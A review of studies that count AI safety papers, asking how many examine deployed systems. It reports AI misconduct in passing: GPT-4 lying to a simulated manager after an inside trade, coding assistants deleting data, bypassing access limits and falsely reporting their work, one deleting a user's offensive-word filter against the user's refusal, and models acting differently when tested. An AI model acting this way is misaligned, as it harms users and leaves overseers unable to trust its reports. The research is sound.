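| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Enhancing human feedback means finding better ways to train models on people's judgements, including on tasks where people struggle to judge the answers. It roughly corresponds to the tracker's alignment training and scalable oversight categories, which together make up 26.7% of conference safety papers. The company share is higher, but the category is very broad, ranging from techniques that already make commercial chatbots more helpful to speculative schemes in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Interpretability and robustness have similar shares in both counts, even though the two sets of papers come from different periods and organisations.

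The count stops in mid-2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Delaney and colleagues also considered how reputation, regulation and commercial usefulness might affect future research. They expected companies to have little added incentive to work on multi-agent safety, safety by design or model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deception, in order to study it). The conference tracker later counted 45 papers on multi-agent safety and five on model organisms. Both topics remained small at the conferences, but these figures cover all institutions, so they don't test the prediction about companies.

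The table has no row for research on deployed systems because the study left that work out. Delaney and colleagues studied "safe AI development", meaning how to build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They excluded research on reducing the risks of systems already in use, on monitoring and evaluating models after release, and on the wider setting in which a system operates. The 80 papers are therefore not evidence that companies neglect post-deployment research.

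The companies might also keep such research private. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing work on robustness could help attackers, and that some safety findings could help competitors improve their models. Writing a paper also takes time that a company may prefer to spend on other work. So even an accurate count of published papers can give a poor picture of the research done inside a company.

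*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is a later, informal estimate of the share of the companies' public research that concerned safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A Google language model classified each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted curves to estimate how each company's safety share had changed. OpenAI's was rising, Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, and Anthropic's was falling.

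The comparison is weak evidence about the companies' priorities. A research paper and a post on a company's front page take different amounts of work, and OpenAI appeared to publish posts more selectively than Anthropic. In the comments, one reader pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety articles because they appear only on a separate alignment blog. Another objected that companies rarely publish research on improving their most advanced language models, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science. The denominator therefore omits much of the capabilities work that matters for the comparison.

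This count measures the share of all company publications that concerns safety, whereas Delaney and colleagues divide safety papers among topics. Neither classification records whether a study observed a product in use, so even a perfect version of this count would not measure deployment research.

Company papers are also a small part of the published field. The tracker's creators searched the full texts of the conference safety papers for links to known safety organisations and funders. They found Google DeepMind authors on 107 papers, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51, so the three companies together appeared on at most about a tenth of the papers. The share of safety papers linked to any organisation or funder on the creators' list fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

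The creators estimate that their search missed around 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the fall. Most of the recent growth therefore seems to have come from people outside the established safety organisations. A corpus that relies on a list of those organisations would miss most of that growth.

### Is the field mostly theory?

Very few of the 383 reviewed papers dealt explicitly with human extinction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the published work doesn't match public debate, which often treats AI safety as research on whether a superintelligent system might end humanity. The topic counts also give little support to the criticism that safety research is mostly theory.

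Agent foundations, the most plainly theoretical topic in the tracker, accounts for 27 of 2,328 papers. Another 26 papers are on policy and governance and eight are on strategy and forecasting, for a total of 61, or 2.6%. In Silva's figures, agent foundations also fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

Topic is an imperfect guide to method. A paper on alignment training might contain only a proof, so the true share of theory could be well above 2.6%. The 383-paper review is better evidence because it classified papers by method, based on a full reading of each. According to Kasirzadeh's summary, about two thirds of those papers proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

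"Proposed or tested" is broad enough to include an algorithm that nobody had tried out. Even if all of the roughly 10% of papers with theoretical algorithms and proofs fall within the two thirds, removing them would leave more than half of all papers. Some of the remaining proposals may also lack experiments, so this is not an exact count of empirical work, but a large share of them would have to be theoretical for the charge to hold.

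The choice of sources favours experiments. Much theoretical work on AI safety appears on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which neither count includes. Someone who reads mainly those sites might reasonably conclude that theory dominates, but it does not appear to dominate papers in journals and at large conferences.

A better-supported criticism would be that much of the experimental work takes place in simulations or on standard datasets. The two counts are compatible with this, because researchers can develop a method for a practical purpose, such as reducing harm, and test it carefully before anyone uses it outside a laboratory.

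### Why a topic does not reveal a setting

Red-teaming research can cover very different settings. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, that it was a stock trader in a simulated company. The model received inside information, used it to make a profitable simulated trade, and then gave its simulated manager a false explanation. The test exposed deception under conditions the researchers had set, although OpenAI was already selling access to the model.

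Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested an AI system for dangerous failures, but they tested a finished product, ChatGPT Health, including its suicide crisis banner. Both studies could reasonably be called "red-teaming", although only the ChatGPT Health study tested the protections around a model.

Monitoring is a more misleading label, because the word suggests a system already in use. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use "lack of monitoring" for a group of risks that includes the difficulty of understanding how a model works. One of their two most-cited examples is a study of whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's answer, can be trusted. A researcher can test this with stored images and a model that has no users.

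The Nairobi study by Korom and colleagues, by contrast, recorded both how often clinicians used a tool during real visits and whether they made mistakes. This is monitoring in the everyday sense, and a set of stored images could not have produced those results. A topic classifier might still label the paper "medicine" or "clinical decision support" rather than "monitoring".

The word "monitoring" can also refer to different work in safety and ethics papers. In their later map of the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found chain-of-thought monitoring only among the safety papers. This means reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer, in the hope of catching bad intentions early. The ethics papers included work on monitoring online information ecosystems. A count that begins by removing ethics papers would miss this work, which might matter more to someone interested in what AI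 does after release.

A paper's topic doesn't always show whether the research studies a deployed system. A team could test chain-of-thought monitoring on transcripts from a laboratory exercise, or a company could run it on a product's live traffic. Developers can evaluate a model during training, just before release or long afterwards. Even interpretability, which seems the easiest topic to class as laboratory work, can involve deployed systems, since an engineer could use the same tools to find out why a chatbot gave a real customer dangerous advice.

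Using topics to estimate how many papers study deployed systems gives very different answers depending on which topics are counted. If only monitoring counts, the share of papers in the tracker is 2.3%. Adding safeguards, because products need them, raises it to 10.8%, and adding red-teaming, because people often test finished products, raises it to 23.1%. Each choice can be defended without reading the papers, and all three figures could be far from the share of papers that studied a system in use.

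## Deciding what counts as work on a deployed system

A coder can decide whether a paper concerns a deployed system by looking at the risk it discusses, the evidence it uses, the safeguard it studies or the conclusion it reaches. Many papers would count under one of these tests but not under another.

Under the risk test, a paper counts if the harm it discusses would arise while people are using a system. A study of whether a medical chatbot recommends dangerous combinations of drugs would pass, even if the researchers wrote every question themselves. The keyword lists that Strauss and colleagues use to find papers on medicine, finance and other high-risk areas come closest to this test. A coder can usually apply the test from an abstract, but many papers pass, because most safety papers mention some real-world harm a system might do. The test works better if the harm has to be the paper's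 main subject.

Under the evidence test, a paper counts if its data come from real use, such as conversation logs, patients' charts or incident reports. Silva's "deployed case" label is a version of this test. The test doesn't measure quality, since it would include a paper based on a few user anecdotes but exclude a careful simulation.

Under the safeguard test, a paper counts if it studies a protection that operates during use, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers or a rule that an assistant must ask before it deletes a file. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count, because the developer does it before release, even though the model refuses requests during use. Researchers can test a filter on prompts they invented, so a paper can pass without any evidence from use. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction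 to the titles of 28,560 papers from three machine learning conferences. It estimates that there is 8 to 12 times as much training-time work as deployment-time work, but the estimate relies on title keywords and on incomplete copies of some proceedings pages.

Under the conclusion test, a paper counts if it reaches a deployment-level claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for conference reviewers, offers a possible rule for identifying such claims. It separates descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is safe enough to release. It treats a claim as normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion argues for a deployment decision, places a model above or below a danger threshold, or calls its protections adequate.

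That rule needs adjusting before a coder can use it here. Some claims about deployment are only descriptive, such as Korom and colleagues' finding that clinicians opened an early version of their tool in only about 60% of visits. Descriptive claims are also hard to tell apart from safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues give "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" as an example of a safety claim, but by their own rule a percentage is only descriptive until someone uses it to justify a decision.

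The conclusion test also favours authors who overclaim. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a medical chatbot. One writes that the chatbot is safe for clinics, and the other reports only how the model answered the test questions. Only the first paper passes, although both contain the same evidence.

### Six papers under the four tests

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is an interpretability paper about very small neural networks. The researchers trained these networks on artificial data to find out how a network can represent more features than it has neurons, and nobody uses these networks for anything else.

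*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured a kind of hallucination in which a model writes code that relies on a nonexistent software package. According to *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), the study tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples and found over 205,000 different invented package names. The danger would arise in use, because an attacker could publish a malicious package under one of these names and wait for a developer to install it, but the study's samples came from the researchers' own prompts.

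*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) used one language model to write and refine attacks on others. The targets included commercial models reached through a programming interface, which lets outside software send text and receive replies.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to analyse the public's conversations with its chatbot, Claude. A language model summarises each conversation, the tool groups similar ones, and the model then describes each group without identifying details. Staff can then look for patterns of use and abuse without reading the raw conversations. The researchers ran the tool on a million conversations. As Strauss and colleagues point out, Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app but not businesses that reach Claude through the programming interface, so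 even this evidence covers only part of Claude's use.

Al Hasan and Biswas collected failures that developers reported while using coding assistants. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used laboratory tests to argue that a Google model could not do severe harm by scheming inside the company.

| Paper | Risk arises in use | Evidence comes from use | Safeguard acts during use | Conclusion is about use |
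|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues: tiny networks | No | No | No | No |
| Spracklen and colleagues: invented packages | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Chao and colleagues: jailbreaks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Phuong and colleagues: scheming | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Al Hasan and Biswas: coding failures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tamkin and colleagues: Clio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six papers pass the risk test, three pass the conclusion test and two pass the evidence test. Only Clio clearly passes the safeguard test. These papers are illustrations, not a sample, but they give some idea of how much the choice of test could change a percentage.

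Some of the entries are debatable. Spracklen and colleagues tried several remedies for invented packages, including letting the model look up real packages, which would act during use, and retraining the model, which would not. Chao and colleagues mainly attacked refusals that training had built into the models, and a coder who counted those refusals as acting during use would change the "No" for that paper to "Yes". Recording four answers for each paper takes a little longer than recording one, but it lets readers see where such decisions matter.

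### Failures of coding assistants in use

Al Hasan and Biswas studied assistants that can edit a developer's files, run commands and connect to outside services, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads the code. They looked for unintended harm during ordinary work and left out deliberate attacks. They needed two collections because they wanted to compare the failures developers encounter with those researchers study.

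For the research literature, the researchers began with 68,816 papers published at 22 conferences and other venues from 2020 to 2025. Filtering by safety keywords left 19,350, and filtering those by programming keywords left 2,302. Three language models then voted on whether each remaining paper was mainly about code generation, which left 462. The researchers read these and kept 148 that reported clear failures. They followed citations to and from the 148 and found 37 more, for a total of 185.

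To find failures in use, they took 16,586 issues about 13 AI models and tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, from GitHub, where developers share code and report software problems. The same three language models narrowed these to 789. Three people, including the lead author, read those and confirmed 547 safety failures, or 3.3% of the original set. On two trial batches, the other two readers agreed almost perfectly with the lead author (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 and 1.00).

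The readers sorted the failures into 33 types, and one report could have several. The table shows some of the types with the largest differences between the two collections. The percentages are shares of the 547 reports.

| What the assistant did | Failures reported by developers | Research papers on it |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 (40.4%) | 2 |
| Destroyed files or data | 134 (24.5%) | 0 |
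| Got round limits on its access | 100 (18.3%) | 0 |
| Lost track of earlier decisions or constraints | 89 (16.3%) | 1 |
| Claimed to have done work it had not done | 86 (15.7%) | 0 |
| Wrote insecure code | 41 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Invented a software package | 1 (0.2%) | 6 |
| Reproduced protected code | 1 (0.2%) | 10 |

The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures, or nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity. Developers lost data in 170 cases and suffered a security breach in 101. Over 65% of the failures happened while an assistant was fixing a bug or setting up software. That share may partly reflect how often developers ask for such work, but about two thirds of these failures were also high or critical, compared with less than half of those in writing documentation.

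Tests of coding assistants usually check whether the final code works, which would have missed several of the reported failures. One developer told Claude Code to add new code to a live system without changing any existing code. The assistant changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the assistant then wrongly reported that it had undone the change. A test that scored only the new code could miss both the forbidden edit and the false report.

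In another case, an assistant set up a cloud database that cost $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill that should have been about $30. The database worked, so a test that ended when the task did would have recorded a success.

A safeguard caused one of the failures. A developer was writing a filter to block offensive usernames, which meant listing the offensive words. The assistant treated the list as a violation of its content rules and deleted the code, even though the developer had selected "No" when asked to approve the change. A standard test of whether a model refuses harmful requests would probably not include this situation.

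Researchers could reproduce all three cases in a laboratory by giving an assistant a realistic project and recording every file it changed and every service it bought. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend roughly this kind of test. But researchers have to know which failures to look for, and reports from real use are a good way to find out.

The reports also help show whether a failure comes from the model or the software around it. In a sample of 15, the researchers traced nine failures to the model and six to the surrounding software. Most reports lack the internal records needed to confirm the cause, and 15 cases are too few for a reliable percentage. Still, if the split is even roughly right, tests of the model alone would miss many failures.

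The study has no failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Developers are also more likely to report a deleted project than a small nuisance, so the true share of severe failures is probably below 60%. Public GitHub pages provide little information about private company projects, and most of the cases came from a few popular tools, including Claude Code.

The column of research papers needs even more caution. Al Hasan and Biswas describe several earlier studies of security flaws in code written by language models, yet they list no papers under insecure code, perhaps because they considered that work security research and outside their subject. A zero in the table is therefore weak evidence that nobody has studied a failure. The researchers also warn against directly comparing the numbers of papers and reports.

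A software engineering conference accepted the study for October 2026. Silva's corpus includes no software engineering conferences, so a count drawn from the same venues would omit the study under any definition of "deployed".

### Interfaces, internal use and simulations

Some papers are hard to classify even after a coder has chosen a test. Research on a commercial model through its programming interface is a common example. People use the model, but the researchers may reach it without the filters and standing instructions in the company's app. Strauss and colleagues note that safety then becomes the outside developer's responsibility, and that little or no research has been published on how widely or how well developers add their own protections.

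A jailbreak that works through a model's API is most informative about products whose developers add little to the model. It might fail in the company's own app because a filter catches it. The app could also be easier to attack in other ways, for example if it lets the model read a user's email and the API doesn't. It seems best to put papers that test jailbreaks through the API in a separate category for released models tested without a product. Researchers who also add the instructions and filters that a particular clinic uses are testing the clinic's product, though without its patients.

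A company's engineers might rely on a model for months before the public can use it. Under a count based on release dates, research on that model would be pre-deployment, although the model is already doing real work and could already cause harm. Records of what it did in the engineers' projects should pass the evidence test, but its answers to prepared problems should not, even if the engineers use the model every day.

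The word "internal" can also cover very different settings. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument by Phuong and colleagues, which concerns "internal deployment". The reviewers could not tell whether this meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also could not tell which teams would use the model, for what tasks, or who would supervise it. A coder needs at least these details to judge whether a paper's evidence matches the setting it describes.

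In a simulated deployment, researchers imitate the setting in which people would use a system, as in the experiment where GPT-4 traded stocks for an invented company. Simulations let researchers repeat a situation many times and stage accidents that no hospital or bank would allow. They can include filters and human supervisors, so a paper that uses one may pass the risk and safeguard tests. It should still fail the evidence test, because no real customer or patient depended on the outcome.

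Making a simulation more realistic helps, but a model may still behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

Some studies are partly simulated. If researchers replay old customer conversations through a new model, only the questions come from real use. A coder could record the source of the questions and answers separately. A supervised trial such as the one in Boston is easier to classify, since real patients took part for their own care. It passes the evidence test, with a note that a physician was watching.

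### A claim about deployment that rests on tests of a model

The Google DeepMind paper passes the conclusion test but fails the evidence test, and the external review is an intermediate case. Phuong and colleagues wrote a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its top claim is that "AI model X" could not do severe harm in "deployment Y", even if it were misaligned.

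The argument has two main steps. First, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of itself and its surroundings to act on, to do severe harm. Second, the model lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence for the second step comes from tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models attempted tasks the researchers had designed.

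As Barrett and colleagues point out, the evidence covers only specific models and a loosely defined internal setting. The case uses X and Y as placeholders and does not specify whether "model X" means the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. A model that fails a stealth task in a test might do better in actual use if it has more tools or information from earlier tasks. The paper also suggests that its approach could extend to use outside the company, but does not examine how internal and external use differ.

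The top claim is also worded more broadly than the paper. The paper mostly concerns severe harm through scheming, and its abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of it. The top claim has no such qualification and doesn't mention scheming, so someone who read only that claim could take it to cover any kind of harm, including misuse by people.

The six reviewers together spent about four months of working time on the case, with little input from Google DeepMind. They judged that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks in the tests, but weak support to the broad claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They gave the same ratings to the narrow and broad claims about situational awareness.

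More precise wording would fix part of the problem. Google DeepMind could replace X with a named model and its tools, and Y with the teams that use the model, their tasks and the people who supervise them. Readers could then check whether the tests resembled that setting. But the evidence would still come from test tasks, so the claim about deployment would depend on how well those results carry over to the company's daily work.

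## Counting papers on high-risk uses at companies and universities

The claim that only 4% of AI research looks at deployment comes from Strauss and colleagues, who searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses of AI. Their measure is close to the risk test, so a paper can match without containing evidence from a system in use. The 4% is also a share of all the generative AI papers from companies, and most of those papers aren't about safety.

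The study first appeared as a working paper in April 2025, and *IEEE Access* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026. Strauss and colleagues report the same totals in both, 1,178 of 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. In the journal abstract, they call the 1,178 "risk and reliability" papers instead of "safety and reliability" papers. The new label seems more accurate, since the group includes work on privacy and bias that Silva would leave out of safety. The detailed results below are from the 2025 version. Neither version covers the period after March 2025, when much of the recent growth in safety research took place.

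### From 9,439 papers to 1,178

Strauss and colleagues chose five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers from these institutions with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract.

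The search term "transformer" may match irrelevant papers. It names the neural network design behind most language models, but researchers also use that design to recognise images, and electrical engineers use the word for a different device. Any irrelevant papers would make the denominator larger and the final percentage smaller.

OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers also collected work from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, partly by reusing data from Delaney and colleagues. They counted research blog posts but excluded product promotions and system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. They didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they acknowledge that this probably understates the companies' influence.

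They then selected the safety papers in two stages. The first kept any paper with at least one of 23 terms in its title or abstract, including "safety", "bias", "control", "testing" and "trust". This removed roughly half the papers. In the second, they used an OpenAI language model to classify whether each remaining paper was about safety and reliability, which removed about two thirds of them. That left 795 university papers and 383 company papers.

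A language model also assigned each of the 1,178 papers to one of eight categories and gave a reason for its choice.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | measuring what models can do, how they behave and where they fail |
| Alignment (pre-deployment) | making models helpful, harmless and consistent with people's intentions |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | effects of products on society, addictive or persuasive behaviour, commercial incentives, misuse |
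| Ethics and bias | harms to marginalised groups, and systemic bias |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | risks from systems that act autonomously or interact |
| Interpretability and transparency | explaining how models arrive at their outputs |
| Policy and governance | laws, standards, disclosure and institutional rules |
| Privacy and security | attacks, stolen models, poisoned data and privacy violations |

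The paper reports no comparison between the model's labels and human ones, so the error rate is unknown. It is also unclear which model produced the labels, because the main text names o3-mini while the appendix and chart notes mention two others. The researchers have published their code, which should make it easier for others to check.

The categories are a poor measure of how much research concerns deployed systems, because each paper could have only one. A test of a live product for racial bias might be categorized under testing or ethics, and then it would not count as post-deployment research. Several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, were categorized under alignment. This is one reason Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for high-risk subjects.

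### Dividing the credit for a paper

Most of the study's results use fractional counting, which credits an institution with only its authors' share of a paper. Suppose a paper has four authors, two at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a hospital outside the study. OpenAI gets credit for 0.5 of a paper and Stanford for 0.25. The study doesn't count the hospital's 0.25. If the paper has 100 citations, OpenAI gets 50 of them and Stanford 25.

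Under this method, the 9,439 papers in the whole corpus count as the equivalent of 5,105, with 3,578 for the universities and 1,527 for the companies. The 1,178 safety papers count as 693, with 438 for the universities and 255 for the companies. The rows labelled "All Generative AI" in two of the study's tables leave out the safety papers, so their figures are too low to use as denominators. For example, the company row gives 1,272, and adding the 255 safety papers brings the total to 1,527.

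Fractional counting is a sensible way to compare institutions, since computer science papers often have dozens of authors from many places. It is less suitable for estimating what share of research concerns deployed systems. Suppose a company publishes two papers. The first is about a laboratory model and was written entirely by the company's staff. The second is about a chatbot in a hospital, and two of its eight authors work for the company. The company gets 1 credit for the first paper and 0.25 for the second, so the hospital paper makes up only 20% of its total credit, even though it is half of the company's papers. If studies of real use tend to involve more outside partners than laboratory studies do, fractional counting will understate their share.

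Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, or 63%. Microsoft has 369, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have between 62 and 64 each. A low share for companies as a group is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular.

### Alignment, testing and citations

Safety research made up about one in six of the companies' papers and one in eight of the universities'. The companies' safety work focused mostly on alignment and testing, and both areas grew quickly. Policy and post-deployment risks remained small categories. Strauss and colleagues also noted that companies had published little research on the safety of agents, though their data end too early to show whether that has changed.

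They interpret this pattern as a concentration on pre-deployment research, but it partly reflects how they labeled their categories. The alignment category has "pre-deployment" in its name, so every paper placed there counts as pre-deployment by definition, even though engineers can also use alignment methods to fix faults that customers have reported. Their description of bias as a "deployment-stage" issue that companies have neglected has the same problem, because researchers can measure bias in a model that has no users.

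The companies' papers made up 30% of the total but received 60% of the citations, 119,845 compared with 78,858 for the universities' papers. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four universities combined. After allowing for topic, the odds of being among the 1% most cited were about 4.5 times as high for a company paper as for a university paper. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

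Citation totals depend heavily on a few papers. The data omit the full version of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's papers in the study had 17,709 citations in total, so including it would increase that total by nearly three quarters.

### Papers on high-risk subjects

For the result that became the 4% figure, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms from eight lists. Some lists cover settings, such as medicine and finance, and others cover risks, such as misinformation. They searched all the generative AI papers, including those the language model had not classed as safety research.

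The last column of the table below is the number of papers in each row multiplied by the percentage that were safety papers, using the study's figures.

| Subject | Some of the terms | University papers | Company papers | Safety papers among them | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 | 26% | 16.1 |
| Misinformation | misinformation, phishing, spam | 53 | 8 | 38% | 23.2 |
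| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors, factual error | 28 | 24 | 55% | 28.6 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% | 8.1 |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits, testing standards | 15 | 7 | 85% | 18.7 |
| Behaviour | sycophancy, addictive, persuasive, reward-hacking | 16 | 6 | 38% | 8.4 |
| Commercial | advertisements, marketing, hiring, recruiting | 16 | 5 | 28% | 5.9 |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 | 94% | 4.7 |
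| Sum of rows | | 220 | 70 | | about 114 |

The text of the paper gives slightly lower totals, 217 university papers and 67 company papers. These are the source of the published percentages:

- Companies: 67 ÷ 1,527 = 4.4%
- Universities: 217 ÷ 3,578 = 6.1%

Strauss and colleagues don't explain why these totals differ slightly from the sums of the rows. They may have removed papers that matched more than one list, or there may be an error. The text also gives 57 university papers on medicine instead of the table's 53.

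Overall, the universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper, but in the table they published nearly seven times as many on misinformation and about six times as many on medicine. The companies published almost as many papers on accuracy as the universities did, and accuracy made up roughly twice as large a share of their papers (1.6% compared with 0.8%). This is unsurprising, because a chatbot that invents facts is a less useful product.

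The comparison between companies and universities is probably more reliable than either percentage alone, because the same word lists apply to both. Still, universities have medical and business schools, so they would likely publish more papers that mention hospitals or finance even if both groups cared equally about deployment.

Very few of the companies' 67 papers studied how a product might influence its users. Six company papers and 16 university papers matched the behaviour list, and Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. The matched papers received about 4% of the companies' citations and 6% of the universities', so other researchers cited them about as often as the rest.

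### Four percent of what?

The 4% is a share of all 1,527 generative AI papers that the companies published, not of their safety research alone. Most of them (1,272, or 83%) were not safety papers. A paper on making a language model run faster therefore lowers the percentage as much as a laboratory paper on alignment does.

The numerator also includes papers that aren't safety research. By the estimate in the table, only about 114 of the 290 matches were safety papers. The finance list has the lowest proportion of safety papers, at 18%, presumably because many of its papers use language models to analyse financial news or company reports. Such papers may not cover what happens if the model gets something wrong.

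To find the share of safety papers that matched the lists, both the numerator and the denominator should be limited to safety research:

- Matching safety papers: 16.1 + 23.2 + 28.6 + 8.1 + 18.7 + 8.4 + 5.9 + 4.7 ≈ 114
- All safety papers: 438 + 255 = 693
- Share: 114 ÷ 693 ≈ 16%

This is an upper estimate, because a safety paper about medical misinformation could match two lists and be counted twice. The overlap may be small. If duplicates account for the whole difference between the rows and the totals in the text, there were only about six duplicates, and removing all six from the 114 would still leave 15.6%. The calculation also assumes that the safety percentages apply to fractional counts, which the paper doesn't specify.

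The same keyword search matches 4% of all company papers on generative AI and about 16% of safety papers from companies and universities combined. The higher figure better measures how often safety researchers write about high-risk uses, but it doesn't show how many of them studied a deployed system.

### What the keywords find and miss

A laboratory benchmark can easily match the lists. For example, Spracklen and colleagues' study of invented software packages was about hallucinations, so it would match the accuracy list if one of the eleven institutions had published it. But the researchers had the models generate the code for an experiment, and no developer was relying on it. The companies also had more matches on the accuracy list than on any other, 24 of their 70. If all 24 were laboratory studies, excluding them would leave the companies with 46 matches, or 3.0% of their papers.

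Some other terms have a similar problem. Reward hacking is mostly a subject for laboratory research on training. "Data attribution" usually means tracing a model's output back to its training data, which doesn't require users. An abstract could also match by accident if it mentioned "recruiting" volunteers for an experiment or finding "persuasive" evidence.

The lists also miss research on real use. Tamkin and colleagues analysed a million conversations with Claude, but a paper like that need not mention hospitals, hallucinations or any of the other terms. Strauss and colleagues call Microsoft's report on red-teaming 100 generative AI products a notable example of company work on deployment. Its title contains none of the listed terms, so it would be among the 67 papers only if its abstract contained one.

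The medical list seems especially narrow. The terms given are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", without "patient", "doctor" or "medical". The title of Bean and colleagues' experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, would not match. An abstract about patients using a chatbot at home could also fail to match, although it might be just what a reader interested in deployment wants.

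These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. The true share of company papers that study deployed systems could be above or below 4%. Someone could find out by reading the matched papers and a random sample of the unmatched ones. The unmatched sample matters more because a small error rate across so many papers would have a large effect. If 3% of the companies' roughly 1,460 unmatched papers studied a deployed system, that would add about 44 papers to the original count of 67.

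### Four papers on moderation and filtering

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, and they cite this as evidence that researchers neglect the protections companies put around a model. This seems to be their closest equivalent to the safeguard test.

The titles of the four papers suggest that they are about moderating content from people or advertisers. Two describe using AI to review material in Google Ads, one concerns moderation in open-source software projects, and one is about explanations of social bias in toxic content moderation. None appears to examine a filter that stops a chatbot from giving its users dangerous answers.

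If so, there could be fewer than four papers on the safeguards around chatbots. But Strauss and colleagues don't explain how they found these papers, so their search may also have missed some. For example, a search for "moderation" and "filtering" would not find papers that only call these safeguards "guardrails" or "classifiers", as researchers often do.

The two papers on Google Ads also show that deployment research is difficult to identify by subject. They concern an AI system for a large commercial service, which is about as close to real use as a research paper gets. However, neither title matches the commercial list, because the list includes "adverts" and "advertisements" but not "ads".

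### The estimate for testing papers

A footnote in the study gives a figure much higher than 4%. Strauss and colleagues asked two AI systems, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, how many of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with post-deployment issues. They concluded that only around 15–35% did, with a similar split for companies and universities.

This question is closer to the evidence test. OpenAI's model classified work as "post-deployment" if it involved records from real use, studies of users or live monitoring. This category is still broader than evidence from a deployed system, because people in a user study may act out invented situations, as they did in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

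The estimate is rough because both systems worked from titles and abstracts, relied partly on keyword searches, and left a large proportion of the papers unclassified. When the researchers required Claude to classify the rest, it put most of them in the pre-deployment group. An abstract that doesn't mention users may well describe a laboratory study, but requiring a choice could also have affected the result.

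Unclassified papers could change the result substantially. For example, a classification system might put 15 of 100 papers in the post-deployment group and 45 in the pre-deployment group, and leave 40 unclassified. The post-deployment share is 15% if all 40 are pre-deployment studies, and 25% if they divide in the same way as the other 60.

Strauss and colleagues argue that even tests claiming to measure behaviour "in the wild" use known failures of older models, so they can't reveal new kinds of failure or misuse. That criticism is reasonable for a fixed set of questions, although such a test can still show whether a known problem has returned. Yet their own measure would count one of the tests they criticise, HaluEval-Wild, as research on a high-risk subject, because the word "hallucinations" in its title matches their accuracy list.

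### How the public summary described the result

In their paper, Strauss and colleagues mostly describe the 4% as the share of company papers that tackle high-stakes areas, which is a fair description of a keyword search by subject. Their public summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), goes further, saying that fewer than one in twenty company papers examine what happens after a system "meets real users and business contexts". The researchers had searched for words such as "hospital", "financial" and "hallucinations", but had not checked whether the papers examined what happens after deployment.

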